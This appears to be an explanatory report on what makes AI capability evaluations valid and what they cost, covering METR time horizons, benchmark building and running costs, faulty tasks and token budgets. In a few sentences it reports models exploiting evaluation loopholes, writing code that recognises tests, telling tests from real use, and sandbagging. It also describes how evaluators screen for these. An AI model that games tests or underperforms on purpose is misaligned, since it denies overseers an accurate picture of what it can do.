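# Which AI capabilities can be measured, given the cost and difficulty of building evaluations

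## What has to be in place before an AI capability can be measured?

An AI capability is something a system would reliably succeed at if it were trying and properly equipped. An evaluation is the whole procedure for measuring a capability, including the tasks, the test conditions, the grading and the reporting. Many evaluations rest on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. Evaluators can't observe a capability directly. They see only how a system performs with one set of tools, one wording of the instructions and one limit on effort. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) therefore includes the system's settings, tools and budget among the things an evaluation has to specify, along with the task, the judge of the output, the metric and the baseline for comparison.

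Researchers use the resulting scores to track progress and to show that a new method improves on an old one. Developers and regulators use them to help decide whether a system is safe to deploy, and Carro and colleagues note that several key provisions of the European Union's AI Act incorporate benchmarks. Policymakers also face what Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, call an evidence dilemma. Acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The public mostly has to rely on what developers and evaluators publish. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that AI labs should have to report how far AI is speeding up AI development, so that people can have an informed discussion of the risks and safeguards.

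Even specialists are finding such numbers harder to supply. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the nonprofit evaluator METR, reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Six conditions and two examples

Six conditions have to hold before a score supports a conclusion about capability. Two invented examples illustrate them. In the first, an evaluator wants to know whether a model can fix a software bug. The evaluator gives the model the code and a description of the fault, then runs hidden tests on its repair. In the second, the evaluator wants to know whether a model can choose a good research direction. The evaluator describes the state of a field and asks the model which question a small laboratory should take up with a year's budget.

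The evaluator needs enough tasks that are similar enough to the work being measured. Bug-fixing tasks are plentiful because public software projects keep records of bugs and their fixes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a suite of over a hundred broadly similar, self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Research decisions are also common, but they are hard to turn into tasks because a laboratory head who makes one draws on old conversations, half-finished results and a sense of what her colleagues do well, little of which is written down. With patience, an evaluator could write up a few dozen such situations, so research decisions only just meet this requirement.

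An evaluation then needs a grader, which is a program, person or model that decides whether an output succeeds. For the bug, the grader is a program that runs in seconds. It can reject a sound repair or pass one that breaks something the tests do not cover, but a careful engineer can find and correct such errors. No comparable program exists for the research direction. A choice was good if the work succeeded, mattered, and turned out better than the alternatives, which nobody pursued. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives this choice as an example of work where success is "ill-defined or slow to confirm". A panel of experts could judge the choice instead, but the score would then measure agreement with the panel. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator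 Naam argues that reliance on mechanical grading biases benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks and away from fuzzy ones, whose goal is unclear or whose success is hard to check.

A pass also means little unless the evaluator knows how hard the task was. Evaluators usually measure difficulty with a human baseline, a measured attempt by a person at the same task. METR pays skilled professionals, who average about five years of relevant experience, to attempt most of its tasks, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If three engineers fix a bug in 40, 60 and 90 minutes, fixing it counts as a 60-minute task. METR uses many such tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the task length, in skilled-human time, at which the model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50 percent.

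These baselines are less precise than they appear. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the estimated pace of progress changed by less than 10 percent in every variant ErnestScribbler tried. For the research direction, nobody can set even a rough baseline, because one scientist might settle on a question in an afternoon and another after three years, and without a grader there is no way to tell which of them succeeded.

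The model must also have enough tools and budget to show what it can do. The scaffold is the software that gives the model tools, memory and a working loop. Elicitation is the work evaluators do to get the model's best performance, and the token budget limits how much text the model may process and produce in one attempt. METR chooses and adjusts the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, fixes failures that have nothing to do with ability, and checks after the real runs whether the budget was large enough. A model that is fixing a bug needs to read files, edit them and run the program, and an evaluator who doesn't let it run the program is testing something else. Nobody knows how much a model needs in order to choose a research direction. A human group might run pilot experiments for months before choosing, so giving a model an hour with a folder of papers would test a narrower skill.

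Test tasks and their solutions must also stay out of the model's training data. Their presence there, called contamination, can make the test measure recall instead of skill. The model must also be unable to pass without doing the work, for instance by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected outputs. METR searches its runs for such tricks with language models, with keywords and by hand, and several human reviewers then check the suspicious runs. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often exploit loopholes in evaluations and distinguish test settings from real use.

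An evaluator can protect the bug example from contamination by using private code. Contamination is harder to avoid in the research direction example, because the obvious way to get a checkable answer is to ask about an old decision whose outcome is known. An evaluator could ask what a laboratory should have worked on in 2015, for instance, but the model's training data includes the history of the field since then.

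Lastly, the test has to be ready while scores still vary. If every model fails every task, or passes nearly all of them, the scores can't be used to tell models apart. The second case is called saturation, and it can happen quickly. Most of the tasks behind METR's original time horizons took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In January METR (2026) expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Just over three months later, on 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

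Evaluation builders can replace easy bugs with harder ones, though this takes more work. Most of the problems with evaluating research decisions come from the lack of a grader. Old decisions can be graded by their known outcomes, but the model may have seen those outcomes in training. New decisions avoid this contamination, but their outcomes take years to become known, and by then the model that made the decisions is obsolete.

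### Why failures prove less than successes

Evaluators cannot test the choice of research directions well, but this is not evidence that models choose badly. Failures on tests that do meet the conditions call for similar caution. If a model repairs the bug, and the evaluator has ruled out leaks and tricks, then the model can repair that bug. The success sets a lower bound on what the model can do. A failure is poor evidence of an upper bound, because the cause may have been a clumsy scaffold, a missing tool, an ambiguous instruction, a budget that ran out or a faulty test. The model may also have been sandbagging, the term Bengio and colleagues use when a model performs below its capabilities on an evaluation.

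A success can be much stronger evidence of ability than a failure is of inability. *Position* (Jo and Wilson, 2026), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, describes a model from educational testing with two error rates. The slip probability *s* is the chance that a test-taker who has all the required skills still gets the answer wrong. The guess probability *g* is the chance that a test-taker who lacks them gets it right, by luck or by a shortcut. By Bayes' rule, a success multiplies the odds that the system has the skills by (1 − *s*)/*g*, and a failure multiplies the odds that it lacks them by (1 − *g*)/*s*. If *g* is 0.01 and *s* is 0.3, a success multiplies the odds by 70, while a failure multiplies them by only 3.3.

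Those values are made up, but there is reason to expect the pattern. Evaluators can keep *g* low by choosing tasks such as repairing a program, where random edits almost never work. On a multiple-choice question with four options, *g* is about 0.25, so a single success proves much less. Evaluators can also read the record of a successful run to see how it came about. They can't control *s* in the same way, because it depends on tools, prompts and working methods that nobody has tried.

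Repeating a task helps less when the failures share a cause. If slips were independent, a capable system with *s* at 0.3 would fail six times in a row in fewer than one case in a thousand. But a system that lacks a tool in the first run also lacks it in the sixth. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Six failures alone don't show whether a task is beyond the model or the same obstacle stopped it each time.

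Lower bounds also have limits. One success in six runs shows that the model can sometimes do the task, but a capability is something it does reliably. Fixing a bug is only a small part of software engineering, so it doesn't show that the model can do the rest. Upper bounds can become firmer if the score stops changing even as evaluators improve the scaffold and raise the budget. But they remain provisional, which complicates safety decisions that depend on what a system cannot do.

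### A score is an inference

Even a clean table of passes and fails does not amount to a measured capability. Jo and Wilson argue that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability has already assumed a theory of what being capable at the task means. The common practice of averaging over all tasks rests on classical test theory, in which the observed score is a true score plus random error:

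φ = θ + ε

Here θ is the true score, and ε averages zero and does not depend on θ. Taking the average also treats all tasks as equally informative. Item response theory, which underlies many modern exams, drops that assumption. In its simplest version with both parameters, the probability that a system with ability θ solves task *i* is

P(success) = σ(*a*ᵢθ − *b*ᵢ)

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, *b*ᵢ is the difficulty of the task and *a*ᵢ expresses how sharply it separates strong systems from weak ones. Two models that each solve 60 tasks out of 100 are equals under classical test theory. Under item response theory they can receive different ability estimates, if their errors fall on tasks with different values of *a*.

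Both theories were developed for testing people, and both treat errors as random noise. Jo and Wilson object that the errors of AI systems are often systematic, because performance shifts with the phrasing of a question, the sampling settings and the surrounding context. Adding questions to a benchmark does not remove a shift that all the questions share.

METR's time horizon is a case where the theory affects how one reads a headline number. METR fits a logistic curve to a model's chance of success and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. In symbols, for a task that takes a person time *t*,

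P(success) = σ(β(log *H* − log *t*))

where *H* is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls off. The formula assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for the AI system. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed this assumption and recomputed the horizons for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and rose at a roughly steady rate elsewhere. An advance from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. A reader who takes equal multiples for equal progress will misjudge one of them.

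### Building a test and running it

Meeting the six conditions costs money both in building the test and in running it. Building it means collecting or writing tasks, making graders and paying people for baselines. Running it takes computing power and staff time, and this expense recurs with every new model and every change of scaffold. METR's runs, about a thousand for each model, should in theory finish in a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because the software breaks, tasks need repair and reviewers have to go through suspicious runs.

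A test can be expensive to build but cheap to run, or the reverse. Specialists may spend months writing an exam that a model completes in minutes, while a request for a large working program takes one sentence to write but a great deal of computing to attempt. Saturation mainly affects the building cost, because that cost is spread across all the models tested while the test is still informative. If a suite costs $1 million to build, that comes to $50,000 per model when it serves twenty models, but $200,000 per model when models outgrow it after five.

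## What does it cost to build an evaluation?

Most of the money that goes into building a test pays for people's time. A short formula gives a rough estimate of the total:

total cost = *N* × (design + *k* × *T* × *w* + checking)

Here *N* is the number of tasks, *k* is the number of human baselines for each task, *T* is the hours a person needs to complete a task, and *w* is the hourly cost of that person's time. Design includes finding or writing the task and building its grader. Checking means confirming that the instructions are clear, that someone can solve the task, and that the grader accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. The formula leaves out elapsed time, which matters because models keep improving while the builders work.

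### Where the money goes

For short tasks, design costs more than human baselines. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026), a paper on building coding benchmarks automatically, says the makers of FrontierCode, a hand-written benchmark, report that each task took software maintainers over 40 hours of work. If an engineer can solve such a task in an hour, two baselines add two hours. If design still takes 40 hours and both kinds of work cost the same per hour, two baselines cost more than design once a task takes an engineer more than 20 hours.

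Evaluators now need tasks that take a specialist about 32 hours, because the leading models solve most of the shorter ones. Two baselines for each of 50 such tasks would take 50 × 2 × 32 = 3,200 hours of work. One estimate from within the field is that this would cost over $1 million, or about $310 an hour, before design and checking. That rate is high for a software engineer, but few people can finish such tasks, and the evaluator also has to find and manage them. At $100 an hour, the same baselines would cost $320,000.

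Failed attempts add to the cost because only successful ones are used to measure a task's length. If half of all attempts fail, an evaluator has to pay for about four to get two usable times. In the example, that could mean as many as 6,400 hours, though some people would give up early. Builders also discard tasks. The pipeline in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* produced 242 finished tasks from 338 suitable coding sessions, so builders pay for about 1.4 candidates per finished task. Discards also add to the cost of tasks written by hand, where each candidate is much more expensive.

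Evaluators can save money by estimating how long a task would take a person instead of paying someone to do it. METR has measured baselines for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its expanded suite that take eight hours or more, and uses estimates for the other 26. Random errors in these estimates have little effect on the overall trend, because the suite's tasks range from a few seconds to many hours. But if the estimates for long tasks are mostly too high or mostly too low, the newest models' time horizons will be wrong in the same direction, which will distort any conclusion about whether progress has recently sped up.

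Builders can also choose a kind of task that needs less human work. In a podcast from Epoch AI, a research organisation that builds benchmarks, the engineer Tom Adamczewski describes MirrorCode, which Epoch developed with METR. The model has to rebuild an existing command-line program without seeing its source code. It gets the documentation and a working copy of the program, which it can run on any input. The original program supplies the correct output for each input, so nobody has to write an answer key. The builders can make the task harder by picking a bigger program, from a ten-line utility to one with tens of millions of lines, such as the Linux kernel.

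MirrorCode saves the cost of human baselines by not collecting them, so nobody has measured how hard its tasks are for people. When Adamczewski spoke, the largest program that models could definitely rebuild was a converter for the Markdown text format, originally about 16,000 lines of code. He guesses that an experienced engineer would need several weeks to rebuild it without AI help, but calls this extremely speculative.

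Some design work is hard to speed up even with more money. FrontierMath: Open Problems, another Epoch benchmark, consists of unsolved math problems. Each problem has to interest mathematicians and have a solution that a program can verify. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, says the bottleneck is coming up with ideas for problems. Many mathematicians can look for problems at the same time, but Burnham reviews every one himself, which limits how fast the benchmark can grow.

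### What some benchmarks have cost

The cost figures for finished benchmarks cover different parts of the formula, so they give only a rough range. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions from late 2023, cost around $100,000, which shocked many academics at the time. Most of the effort went into design and checking. Experts wrote the questions, and several other experts reviewed each one and tried to answer questions outside their own field. This let the builders show that a chemistry question was hard even for a physicist.

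Collecting baselines took up more of the effort in HCAST and RE-Bench, two collections of tasks that METR built to test models on software and machine-learning work. It took several researcher-years, and the baselines are still incomplete.

Outsiders have estimated the cost of GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of office work, which has 30 tasks for each of 44 occupations, or 1,320 in total. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the tasks cost more than $500,000 to produce, or at least $380 each, based on the number of tasks, the number of reviews, the hours involved and the workers' wages. Wan and colleagues have only low to medium confidence in this figure. Adamczewski guesses that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on the benchmark. The two figures are compatible because the first is a minimum and covers only the production of the tasks.

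Wan and colleagues spent less than $1,000 producing their test questions, many of which were written by a language model. The questions cover far more occupations than GDPval, but the researchers concede that GDPval's published tasks are of better quality. Those tasks involve documents more like the ones people produce at work, and they test whether a model can use tools and search the web. The cheaper questions mostly test what a chatbot can write in reply to a request, so the two benchmarks differ in cost partly because they measure different things.

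### Building for models that do not exist yet

The price of a benchmark should also be weighed against how long it stays useful. Burnham considers GPQA saturated only from the winter of 2025, two years after its makers built it. Spread over 24 months, $100,000 comes to about $4,200 a month. The host of the Epoch AI podcast says that most benchmarks saturate within months and that very good ones may last a year or two. The hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of research-level mathematics, came out in July 2025 and lasted about 14 months before Epoch declared it saturated.

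A builder therefore has to design for models that do not exist yet. Suppose the leading models' time horizon, the length of tasks they can do half the time, doubles every 3.6 months. Suppose also that a new suite takes a year to build and should stay useful for another year. In those 24 months the horizon doubles 24 / 3.6 = 6.7 times, so the suite needs tasks about 100 times (2^6.7) as long as today's horizon. By the time the suite is released, the horizon will already have grown about tenfold.

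The table shows what baselines would cost for task lengths starting at 16 hours, the limit of what METR's current tasks can reliably measure. The costs are again based on 50 tasks, two baselines each and $310 an hour.

| Point in time | Horizon of the leading models | Hours of baseline work | Cost of baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building starts | 16 hours | 1,600 | $0.5 million |
| Release, after one year | 160 hours | 16,000 | $5 million |
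| End of useful life, after two years | 1,600 hours | 160,000 | $50 million |

The last row assumes that all 50 tasks are as long as the horizon at the end of the second year. A sensible suite would also include shorter tasks for the earlier months. If the builders spread the lengths evenly between 160 and 1,600 hours on a logarithmic scale, the average task would take about 625 hours and the baselines would cost $19 million. The calculation also assumes that the trend continues, that the hourly rate stays the same and that every attempt succeeds. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If horizons doubled every seven months, the tasks would need to be about 11 times as long as today's and the last row would fall to a little over $5 million. The newest models may already have horizons well past 16 hours, which would raise every figure in the table.

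Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. A person who works 40 hours a week needs 40 weeks for a 1,600-hour task, which leaves 12 weeks of the building year to design the task, check it and deal with failed attempts. Hiring more people doesn't help, because the time a team of ten takes is a different measurement from the time one person needs. Delay makes the problem worse. Each additional month raises the required task length by about 21 percent, or 340 hours at this point, while a full-time worker can do only about 170 hours of work in a month, so measured baselines can't keep up at these lengths, whatever the budget.

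A more modest plan is to build a suite in six months and expect it to last only another six. Its tasks would need to be ten times as long as today's, and the baselines would cost about $5 million. The evaluator would get half as many months of use from it and would have to start on the next suite almost immediately.

Even without baselines, a benchmark may not be ready in time. Adamczewski expected MirrorCode to be very hard for AI systems, but models could solve many of its early tasks before its release. He concludes that builders can underestimate progress even when they think they have allowed for it.

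### Errors in finished tests

Builders in a hurry may be tempted to check less, but even careful builders miss many errors. In June 2026, Epoch published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* as part of a correction of the whole FrontierMath benchmark, which addressed errors in 42 percent of the benchmark's problems. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software bugs, and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4 percent of the audited problems had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. About 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark, are also reported to be faulty.

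These percentages are not directly comparable because OpenAI chose problems that models tended to fail, where one would expect most of the broken ones to be. The 138 problems made up 27.6 percent of the benchmark, so the faulty ones OpenAI found come to about 16 percent of the whole set. The share of faulty problems among the rest is probably much lower than 59.4 percent.

Broken tasks limit how high a score can go. If *q* is the share of broken tasks, *p* is the model's success rate on sound tasks and *r* is its success rate on broken ones, then

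observed score = (1 − *q*) × *p* + *q* × *r*

If broken tasks reject every correct answer, *r* is zero for an honest solver, and even a perfect model can't score above 1 − *q*. With *q* at 16 percent, as in the SWE-bench Verified example, the ceiling would be 84 percent. The real ceiling is less clear because a faulty test may accept some correct repairs and reject others. A model can also pass a faulty test by reproducing an official solution it has already seen. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A very high score on a benchmark with many broken tasks may therefore indicate contamination.

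Faulty tasks distort a benchmark's results more as models improve. If 5 of a benchmark's 100 tasks are impossible to pass, a model that solves 60 percent of the sound tasks fails 43 tasks, only 5 of them because of the benchmark's faults. A model that solves 95 percent of the sound tasks fails about 10, and half of those failures come from the faulty tasks. Anyone who studies the second model's failures to learn what it can't do will spend much of the time looking at broken tests. When two strong models' scores differ by a point or two, the models may also differ only in how they handle faulty tasks.

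High reliability is especially hard to measure. For some work, a system is worth using only if it succeeds 98 or 99 percent of the time, because its mistakes are expensive or hard for people to catch. But if 2 percent of the test tasks at every length are broken, even a perfect model scores only 98 percent. Its 99 percent horizon, the longest task length at which it succeeds 99 percent of the time, would then be reported as zero. The usual 50 percent horizon hardly changes, because a true success rate of 51 percent is measured as about 50.

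Even with perfect tasks, a model has to pass about 300 of them without a failure before an evaluator can say with 95 percent confidence that its success rate is above 99 percent. This is because a model with a true success rate of 99 percent passes *n* independent tasks in a row with probability 0.99 to the power of *n*, which falls below 5 percent at *n* = 299. If the model fails once, the evaluator needs around 470 tasks. If it passes every task in a suite of 50, the evaluator can say only that its success rate is above 94 percent, at the same level of confidence.

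The 300 tasks also have to differ from one another, because small variations on one task won't reveal a different kind of task that the model reliably gets wrong. And because reliability depends on task length, the evaluator needs about 300 tasks in each range of lengths. For 32-hour tasks, with two baselines per task at $310 an hour, the baselines alone would cost about $6 million. The evaluator would then have to make sure that almost none of the tasks were broken. If builders get 1 percent of their tasks wrong, a suite of 300 has only about a 5 percent chance of containing no broken tasks.

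### Whether building benchmarks is still worthwhile

Some researchers who work on long-task suites doubt that this kind of measurement can continue for much longer. They expect the cost of making tasks and obtaining baselines to grow exponentially, while the results become less useful. Most projects that take a person more than 16 hours involve colleagues, background knowledge and changing goals, and a builder has to remove much of this to make a task that a model can do alone and a program can grade. A model's performance on a 160-hour task of this sort may be a poor guide to how it would do on 160 hours of ordinary work. People who want to know how much AI speeds up research could also measure the speed-up more directly.

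Pessimists also argue that evaluations take so long to build that models may saturate a suite before it is complete. The most pessimistic expect that, if progress continues at its current pace, by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities in the leading models.

Adamczewski agrees that benchmarks for more impressive tasks cost more to build, but expects their results to be more valuable too. He argues that if every existing benchmark were saturated, the one team with an unsaturated benchmark would have something enormously valuable. Burnham suggests comparing spending on benchmarks with the revenue of AI companies, and mentions that some of them have annual budgets in the tens of billions of dollars. The $50 million in the table is 0.5% of $10 billion, so the industry could clearly afford it. But according to Burnham, the companies with these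 budgets already run large internal test suites, and an independent evaluator has no such revenue. High value is a good reason for someone to pay for a benchmark, but it doesn't ensure that the results reach the public or shorten a baseline that takes 40 weeks.

Some of the time it takes to build an evaluation is easier to cut. Adamczewski did most of the engineering on MirrorCode and thinks three engineers would have made it much faster. Builders can divide up the work of adding tasks, and AI tools already speed up some of the programming. Epoch AI's two researchers also recommend building in smaller steps, instead of working for months in private and then releasing a finished paper, as academic teams have tended to do. Burnham would start by giving a current model one task by hand, then publish a few tasks from the harder end of the planned range and test models on them while building the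 rest. If models solve them, the builders can stop. In the example with 50 tasks and $1 million of baselines, a trial with five tasks would cost about $100,000 and could save the other $900,000.

Trials are cheap, so there is little reason not to run them. They mainly prevent builders from making an evaluation that is already too easy. If models fail a trial in January, builders still have to guess what models will be able to do by December.

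Burnham also thinks that recent events have made people too pessimistic. He points out that models have made sudden jumps before, around the time of GPT-4 and again when models trained to reason step by step appeared. Each jump saturated some benchmarks, and people came up with harder ones. GPQA dates from before the reasoning models and still took two years to saturate. This is a fair reply to the view that every new benchmark will saturate quickly, but it is less convincing for tasks that take weeks, because GPQA's builders could make their test harder by finding better questions, without paying anyone for hundreds of hours of work on each one.

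His boldest claim is that a benchmark can be useful even if models score 100 percent on the day it comes out. People who may have had only a vague impression that models had improved would now know that models can do a particular set of difficult tasks, provided the tasks are sound and the models did not cheat. That would help a company decide what work to hand over to AI, or help a researcher study how fast software development is changing.

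A perfect score is much less useful to a developer who has to show that a model cannot do something dangerous than to someone describing what models can do, because it sets a lower bound on capability and the developer needs an upper bound. Much of the disagreement comes from this difference in purpose. The pessimists are mostly thinking of safety policies that allow a model's release because it failed certain tests, while Burnham and Adamczewski mostly want to describe what models can do. Builders who want a description can keep adding tasks and learn something from each result, but a safety case requires tasks that the model fails even with good tools and a generous budget, and builders need those tasks before the company decides whether to release the model.

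## What does it cost to run an evaluation, and what does a small budget hide?

Published prices for running an evaluation are easy to misread because they use different units. Some are for a rollout, which is one attempt at one task. Others are for a run, in which one system attempts every task in a benchmark, usually once. The largest figures cover many systems on many benchmarks.

The best public accounts of evaluation costs come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which tests agents, models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. HAL's researchers spent about $40,000 on 21,730 rollouts with nine models and nine benchmarks, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). That averages less than $2 per rollout, but costs vary widely. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) gives a median of $140 and a maximum of $2,829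 for a run of GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, the cost per bug ranged from 8 cents to $32, depending on the model and the scaffold.

| Evaluation | What the cost covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, short version | One agent, 50 bugs, once | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | One agent, 165 tasks, once | $8 to $2,829 |
| MLE-bench | One agent, 75 machine-learning competitions, once | about $5,500 |
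| PaperBench | One agent, 20 research papers, once | about $9,500 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra at one setting | $17,332 to $49,791 |
| HAL | Nine models, nine benchmarks, once each | about $40,000 |

PaperBench tests whether an AI agent can replicate machine-learning papers from scratch. With o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, each attempt cost about $400 in model use, or $8,000 for all 20 papers. Grading with a second, cheaper model cost $66 per paper, or $1,320 in total, and renting processors was an additional expense. Grading with o1 would have cost about $830 per paper, about twice as much as the attempt itself.

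Few evaluation costs are available for the newest models, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a full list for one of them. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's September 2026 model at six levels of reasoning effort on each of two scaffolds. The twelve runs cost about $359,000 in total, nine times what HAL's researchers spent on nine models.

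These figures exclude staff time, which can be as scarce as money. METR says it measures some models late and skips others because of its limited capacity. Spending more also doesn't guarantee a better score. On Online Mind2Web, a web browsing test, one agent cost $1,577 and completed 40 percent of the tasks, while another cost $171 and completed 42 percent.

### Making the test smaller

An evaluator who only wants to know which model is better can often use far fewer questions. HELM, a collection of question sets that Stanford researchers released in 2022, cost roughly $100,000 to run on 30 models. Other researchers later showed that 100 to 200 times less computing could still rank the models in nearly the same order.

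Shortening a benchmark works because sampling error depends on how many questions remain, and barely on how many there were originally. If a model gets half the questions right, its score on 14,000 random questions has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. With 100 questions the standard error is 5 points, which is small enough to separate models that are 20 points apart. Choosing the questions carefully reduces the error further. A method called tinyBenchmarks uses 100 of the 14,000 multiple-choice questions in the MMLU exam to estimate a model's score on the whole exam, with an error of about 2 percent.

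Agent benchmarks have far fewer tasks to remove. A benchmark with 50 tasks can't be cut a hundredfold, and each remaining task still needs a long and expensive rollout. Scores also depend on the scaffold, so a subset of tasks that represents the whole benchmark well for one scaffold may represent it poorly for another.

Ndzomga proposes keeping only the tasks that between 30 and 70 percent of earlier agents solved. This follows from item response theory, in which the information a task gives about ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success. This is 0.25 for a task that half the agents solve, but less than 0.05 for one that 95 percent solve. The filter removed 44 to 70 percent of the tasks, making a test about 1.8 to 3.3 times smaller. Hugging Face puts the range at 2 to 3.5 times. Over the six benchmarks with cost data, the filter would save about $450 of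 the roughly $720 it costs to evaluate a typical agent.

The shortened tests rank agents better than they predict their scores. Ndzomga selected tasks using results from some scaffolds, then tested the selection on agents using a different one. The best selection methods still ordered about 90 percent of agent pairs correctly, but they predicted only 65 percent of the variation in full scores, down from 90 percent when the earlier results could include the tested agent's scaffold.

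The method is limited as a measure of capability because its filter removes tasks that nearly all earlier agents failed, which are the tasks where a new model could show a new ability. If a new model passes all the remaining tasks, the evaluator learns only that it is better than its predecessors. Ndzomga recommends returning to the full benchmark after a large jump in capability, and reporting rankings instead of raw scores from the short version.

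Tests that involve training a model are even harder to shrink. The Well, a collection of physics simulations, is used to test how well different neural network designs learn to predict physical systems. The evaluator trains each design on 16 datasets, using five settings per dataset and running each setting for 12 hours on one high-end processor. That takes 16 × 5 × 12 = 960 processor-hours, or about $2,400 per design. Each data point requires a training run, and stopping the run early would measure how quickly a design starts learning instead of how well it performs by the end. According to Hugging Face, no general method makes such tests cheaper without narrowing what they measure.

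### Paying for the same task eight times

HAL's $40,000 paid for one run of each combination of model and benchmark. Eight runs of each would cost $320,000. Eight runs of a single agent on PaperBench would cost $76,000.

One run gives a reasonable estimate of an agent's average score but little evidence of whether the agent would succeed again on the same tasks. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the success rate fell from 60 percent on a single run to 25 percent when the agent had to succeed at the same task in all eight runs.

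If the agent had a 60 percent chance on every task, it would succeed eight times in a row on only 0.6⁸ = 1.7 percent of them. The actual figure is 25 percent, so the agent must be much more reliable on some tasks than on others. For example, it might always solve a quarter of the tasks and have a 47 percent chance on each of the rest. Its average would then be 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.47 = 0.60, and it would almost never pass one of the harder tasks eight times in a row. Another agent might always solve the same 60 percent of tasks and never solve the others. A single run gives both agents the same score, even though a company could safely give the second agent all the tasks that make up its 60 percent.

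Evaluators seldom report this kind of consistency, and cost is an obvious reason. HAL could have tested one model nine times for the same $40,000, but then its leaderboard would not have compared models. HAL has since paused evaluations of new models to work on reliability.

An evaluator who only wants the share of tasks that an agent passes every time can save some money by stopping each task at the first failure, since further attempts can't change the result. The first agent in the example would then need about 3.4 attempts per task on average instead of eight. If all of HAL's agents behaved like it, the bill would be $136,000 instead of $320,000. But stopping early saves least on the most reliable agents, which are the ones a company is most likely to want to use.

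### The score as a function of spending

The cost of a run and the resulting score also depend on how long the evaluator lets the system work. A note from METR therefore treats the score as a function *s*(*x*), where *x* is the amount of money, tokens or time used. Most evaluations fix *x* and report the score. An evaluator can also raise *x* until the curve flattens, or choose a target score and report the *x* needed to reach it. A single score is enough if the curve flattens early, but if the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, the score is only a lower bound.

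Benchmarks differ greatly in how much a larger token budget raises scores. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with five attempts per task in each condition. Raising the budget from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, though this result rests on only 12 problems and varied a lot between models. Going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added a similar amount on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. On two software benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, the gains over the usual budgets were only 1.3 and 0.3 points, because evaluators already allow up to 7 and 16 million tokens respectively. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, extra tokens made almost no difference.

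Part of the gain comes from the extra tries that a larger budget allows. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers and counted a task as solved if any of them was right. In half the attempts, they also told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. Such feedback is realistic for a programmer who can run the code or a hacker who can see whether the break-in worked. A doctor usually doesn't get it, and on HealthBench models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

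A larger budget can also be wasted. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports that agents on open-ended tasks improve quickly at first, but that one long attempt eventually does worse than several independent attempts that use the same total number of tokens. Human contestants in programming competitions kept improving. A score that levels off as an agent uses more tokens may therefore mean only that the agent should have started again. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and on FrontierMath three of the newest did better with one long attempt than with ten short ones.

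### Why long tasks run out of budget first

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied how much computing a task needs. AISI's *More compute, more capability* covers 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks, in which an agent has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. For each task, the researchers compared the time a skilled person needs with the fewest tokens that any of the agents used to solve it. The relationship was roughly

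tokens needed = *c* × *T*ᵃ

where *T* is the human time, *c* is a constant and the exponent *a* is between about 0.7 and 1.0. With an exponent of 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens. With 0.7, it needs about 1.6 times as many.

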